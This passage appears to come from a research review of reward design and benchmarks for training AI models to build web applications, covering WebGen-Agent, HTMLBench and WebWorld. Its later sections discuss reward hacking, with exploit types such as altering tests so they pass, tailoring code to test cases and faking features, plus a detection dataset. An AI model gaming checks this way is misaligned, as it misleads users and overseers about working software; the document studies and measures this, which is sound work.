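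Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 build sites for about 2,000 requests and kept the 600 builds with an appearance grade of at least 3. Fine-tuning on these builds raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 9.5% to 38.2%, well above the 20.8% of DeepSeek-V3, which had produced the training data. The filter used only appearance grades, but the score on functional test cases also rose, from 1.9% to 29.1%. This is plausible for weak builders, because a site that fails to load both looks bad and does nothing. The link between appearance and function probably weakens once most sites load. The team didn't train a model on unfiltered builds, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

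Later scores on this benchmark are hard to compare because the test setups differ. *MM-WebAgent* (2026) reports 55.4% for GPT-5.1 in Bolt.diy but 43.7% for the same model in OpenHands. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports 85.6% for its own system, which also received a picture of the homepage. *Coding with Eyes* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge instead of Qwen.

### What a tester's false fails would teach

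*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which also uses WebGen-Bench, tested its own testing agent on ten working applications and ten broken ones, with two test cases each. The agent was right in all 20 tests of broken applications but wrongly failed five of the 20 tests of working ones. If these rates held in training, Gupta and Joshi's factor J would be 1 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training would keep most of the learning signal. But with only 20 tests of broken applications, the true rate of false passes could be as high as about 14%.

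Three of the five errors came from the way the agent looked for page elements. In a calculator test case, it had to click the add button, so it searched for the text "Add", but the button was labeled "+". In the other two errors, it rejected small differences, such as a confirmation message worded differently than in the test case. As with the "Presentation" row in WebDevJudge, rewards based on these verdicts would favor builds that use the test's wording.

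### Two scores for every step

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning. Its system builds a site in up to 20 steps. In each step, the coding model edits the files and the system starts the site. If the site runs, a vision-language model, normally Qwen2.5-VL-32B, grades a screenshot of the landing page from 0 to 5 and suggests improvements. Once the coding model judges the appearance good enough, a browser agent tries the requested functions, and the record of its test receives a grade from 1 to 5. The system stops when the site passes this test or after 20 steps.

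In training, the reward for a step is the sum of the two grades. Ordinary GRPO gives everything in one attempt the same weight, but Lu's team calculates a weight for each step. Suppose a model builds the parking application in three steps. The first version gets 4 for appearance and 3 for function. The second step restyles the page but breaks the reservation form, and gets 3 and 1. The third repairs the form and gets 4 and 4. The rewards are 7, 4 and 8, with an average of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 1.70. If these were the only steps in the group, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would give weights of +0.39, −1.37 and +0.98, so training would discourage the edit that broke the form and encourage the repair. In practice, the group contains all the steps from five attempts at the same request.

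Adding the grades lets good appearance make up for poor function. A parking application with a beautiful map but few working functions might get 5 for appearance and 2 for function, while a plain one in which most things work might get 3 and 4. Both total 7, so training would treat them as equally good. But when the same system chooses which version of a site to deliver, it takes the one with the highest browser grade and uses appearance only to break ties, so it would deliver the plain one. Multiplying the grades, as VISTA does for each control, would give 10 and 12 and favor the plain one in training too.

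According to the description of the method, the coding model gives the browser grade by reading the test record, but according to the experimental settings and an appendix, the separate vision-language model gives it. If the first account is right, the model in training graded its own work. The update applies only to its code edits, so training would not directly reward generous grading, but models grade their own work leniently, which could still distort the rewards.

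The published grading prompt also mistakenly tells the judge to mark the test as passed if the record shows a flaw and as failed if it doesn't. The judge probably followed the obvious intention, and the 1-to-5 scale that produces the reward is correct.

### Before and after training

The team first fine-tuned two small models on about 700 of DeepSeek-V3's runs, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 500 requests. The table shows WebGen-Bench results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

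| Training | Accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V3's runs | 38.9% | 3.4 |
| Then rewards from screenshots only | 40.2% | 3.5 |
| Then rewards from the browser agent only | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Then both, with one reward per attempt | 42.5% | 3.5 |
| Then both, with a reward for each step | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Most of the 7B model's improvement came from fine-tuning it to imitate a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then raised its score by 6.5 points, from 38.9% to 45.4%, or about 42 of the 647 test cases. The summary of *WebGen-Agent* reports only this second gain. The other model, Qwen3-8B, went from 34.1% to 38.6% with fine-tuning and then to 43.4% with reinforcement learning.

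Rewarding appearance alone did not make the sites less functional, but it raised the appearance grade by only a tenth of a point, so the model had hardly begun to optimize appearance. The table has one result per variant, and a gap of one or two points amounts to about ten test cases, so the order of the middle rows may be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues also checked the grades by hand. People agreed with 93.6% to 95.6% of the screenshot grades and 89.6% to 92.2% of the browser grades. They saw each grade before judging it, which makes agreement more likely. The builds came from larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, so the check didn't measure how often the grader erred on the small models' sites, or whether it erred more often as training went on. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring that.

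Qwen2.5-VL-32B produced the feedback in training and also runs the browser tests in WebGen-Bench, so the benchmark isn't independent of the reward either. Any fake that the model tends to accept raises both the reward and the benchmark score. Testing the trained models' sites by hand would show whether this happened.

Later training methods report the parts separately. *WebGen-R1* (2026), another reinforcement learning method for websites, gives one figure for interactive checks, one for appearance and one for the share of sites that load without errors.

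### HTMLBench and its points

*HTMLBench-400*, introduced in *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), replaces the browser agent with fixed programs. It has 400 requests for single-file pages, such as tools, games and charts, and 6,000 test cases. Each test case is a short script that clicks, types, presses keys or resizes the window, then checks the result, so rerunning it takes almost no compute. The scripts don't rely on class names or other details specific to one implementation.

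A page can earn 100 points. For a request that needs interaction, they are:

| Part of the score | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | 10 | The browser loads the page without faults |
| Visual design | 20 | A model judge looks at pictures taken during use |
| Functionality | 55 | Weighted share of test cases passed |
| Interactivity | 10 | General checks of controls |
| Code quality | 5 | Automatic inspection of the code |

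Most of the total score comes from browser tests, but the remaining points can make up for lost functionality. Suppose the parking application has 20 equally weighted test cases, worth 2.75 points each. A model then improves the design of a plain build but breaks the reserve and cancel functions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering | 8 | 10 |
| Visual design | 8 | 16 |
| Functionality | 22 (8 of 20 pass) | 16.5 (6 of 20 pass) |
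| Interactivity | 2 | 2 |
| Code quality | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 43 | 48.5 |
| Test cases passed | 40% | 30% |

The total rises by 5.5 points even though the application has lost a quarter of its working functions. If the total were the reward, training would reinforce the revision. Wu's team reports both the total and the share of test cases passed, so that readers don't mistake visual gains for functional ones.

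Something similar happened in a real training run by the same team. In *WebWorld*, training Qwen3.5-4B on unrepaired pages raised its total score from 41.7 to 43.3 but lowered the share of test cases it passed from 35.4% to 26.8%. The extra points came from rendering and code quality, while scores for visual design fell slightly.

The code quality score in that run was 5.9, although the published maximum is 5. Four of the six models the team trained for WebWorld exceed it, but none of the models it only tested do. The scoring may have differed between the two groups, so comparisons of their totals are unreliable. Capping code quality at 5 would leave the 4B model's total at 42.4, still higher than before training.

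Scripted tests can also be too strict for pages that nobody has seen in advance, as the two task lists in the introduction showed. Results on HTMLBench give some reason to suspect this. Claude Opus 4.7 passes 39.8% of its test cases, and the small Qwen3.5-4B passes 35.4%. On MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small interactive applications, they score 86.3 and 48.2 respectively. Either the small model is unusually good at what HTMLBench tests, or the scripts reject many working pages from both models.

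### WebWorld and the repairs that a browser confirms

*WebWorld* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in the usual way of improving web pages automatically. One vision-language model proposes a repair and then judges from screenshots whether the page is better, so it accepts repairs that only look good. In WebWorld, the model still proposes repairs, but a browser runs the page's code and the result determines whether the page is better.

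Each page goes through up to ten rounds:

1. The system opens the page and runs it through 14 fixed kinds of interaction, such as clicking, dragging and filling in a form. It records screenshots, error messages and the state of the page.
2. The vision-language model reads this record and names one fault.
3. The system turns the criticism into a contract, which states a condition that must become true, the actions that will test it, and the conditions from earlier rounds that must stay true. It rejects vague demands such as "make it more polished".
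4. A model writes one repair, which may change only the affected part of the page.
5. The browser repeats the actions. The system accepts the repair only if the new condition holds and all the earlier ones still do.

One published case is a finance page with a row of filter buttons that did nothing. The first contract required the "Today" button to become active after a click, but a button can light up without filtering anything. The second required the account cards to match the filtered rows, so a button that only lit up would fail. In another case, a knife-throwing game, the model added a prominent failure message, and the system rejected it because no action in the game had produced the message.

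The system accepted 42,860 repairs and refused 24,350, which add up to more than the "roughly 60K" that WebWorld says it tested. In 11.5% of the acceptances, the evidence was a visual change confined to the right part of the page, and in 7.3% it was an addition to the page's content that needed no interaction. Nearly a fifth of the training examples therefore don't show that a function began to work.

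Like the sprint contracts in Anthropic's system, these contracts cover only what a model thought of, so they could miss a bug such as a double booking. WebWorld also works only with single-file pages, so its checks don't cover servers or databases, where many faked features are hidden.

### What the accepted repairs taught

WebWorld uses 32,800 of the accepted repairs for supervised fine-tuning, so the browser results serve as a filter on the training data and not as a reward. For comparison, the team trained the same models on an equal number of raw pages. The table gives the total on HTMLBench, with the share of test cases passed in brackets.

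| Size | Qwen3.5 as released | Trained on raw pages | Trained on accepted repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 41.7 (35.4%) | 43.3 (26.8%) | 46.7 (39.3%) |
| 9B | 42.9 (35.1%) | 44.5 (34.1%) | 49.3 (40.6%) |
| 27B | 45.5 (38.4%) | 47.4 (33.5%) | 52.7 (43.2%) |

*WebWorld* reports that the largest model gained 9.7 points in test cases passed when trained on repairs rather than raw pages. Training on raw pages had made the model worse at the test cases, so the gain over the released model is only 4.8 points. On MiniAppBench, the released model scored 76.5, the one trained on raw pages 70.6, and the one trained on repairs 85.5, close to GPT-5.4's 87.7.

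The choice of raw pages matters too. In HTMLCure, the same team trained a 27B model on a different set of raw pages, and it passed 42.6% of the test cases, slightly below the best WebWorld model's 43.2%. HTMLCure's own best model passed 45.2% but had a lower total score than WebWorld's, at 50.6 against 52.7.

The most informative experiment changed only the rule for accepting repairs. All models in the next table have 9B parameters and the same amount of training data.

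| Rule for accepting a repair | Total | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw pages) | 44.5 | 34.1% |
| Repairs without the browser's confirmation | 44.9 | 31.0% |
| Browser check, but earlier functions may break | 46.0 | 31.9% |
| The vision-language model's verdict alone | 48.0 | 33.4% |
| A score | 48.1 | 34.0% |
| The full browser check | 49.3 | 40.6% |

The vision-language model's verdict achieves almost three quarters of the full method's gain in the total score, but no gain on the test cases. Allowing repairs to break earlier functions lowers the pass rate by 8.7 points, which suggests that many repairs fix one thing and damage another.

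The points for functionality rose from 20.3 to 23.1 with the vision-language model's verdict, even though the share of test cases passed fell. The points weight the test cases by importance, so the model may have passed fewer but more important ones. Wu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and each model comes from a single training run.

The total also overstates how well a smaller, selected set of repairs worked as training data. A 9B model trained on 5,000 repairs from at least five accepted rounds deep got a total of 48.8, almost matching the 49.3 from training on all 32,800. But it passed 36.1% of the test cases, against 40.6% with the full set, so the remaining repairs did help.

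### Where gaming has been measured

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing the task. WebWorld's comparison of acceptance rules comes close to measuring this on web pages. It shows that examples chosen by a model judge can raise a score without raising the number of working functions. But the models only imitated a fixed set of pages, so they could not discover and exploit a weakness in the grader.

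WebGen-Agent's models did have that chance, but the published results give accuracy and appearance, not how many features the models faked before and after training. The clearest example of gaming on application-like work, the study by Ma and colleagues with the demonstration page, involved no training; the models took the shortcut within a single job.

The evidence that a model learns a shortcut from a faulty grader comes from other tasks, such as the sums that Egashira and colleagues used. We can only infer that models trained to build applications would do the same. The size of the effect is unknown, because an application gives the model many more ways both to earn the reward honestly and to fake it.

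### Detecting exploitation from the record

A developer could have another model read the records of training attempts and remove the reward from any that cheat. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well models can detect such cheating. Their data set, TRACE, has 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, of which 249 are honest. The rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of exploit, such as changing a test so that it passes, tailoring code to particular test cases, or raising a time limit instead of making a program faster. Claude Opus 4.5 was prompted to write the conversations, and three software engineers reviewed them.

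GPT-5.2 had the highest detection rate, 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it saw several together. The detection rate here is the average of the F1 scores for exploits and for honest records, not the share of exploits found. Random guessing would score about 50%, so even the best model could tell little from a single record. Claude Opus 4.5 never accused an honest agent but missed most of the exploits.

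The models were much better at naming the type of exploit when it left a mechanical trace, such as an altered test, than when they had to understand the purpose of the work. They also trusted the people and agents in the records too much, often calling a record honest when the user had accepted the result or the agent had admitted a shortcut. This is a serious weakness for application builds, because a customer who can't read code will accept a parking application that appears to work.

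Deshpande and colleagues chose groups of records because GRPO also compares several attempts at once. All the models named exploits more accurately when 90% of the records in a group were honest than when 25% were. In training, the share of honest attempts would shrink as a model learned an exploit, so a detector of this kind would work best while the exploit is still rare.
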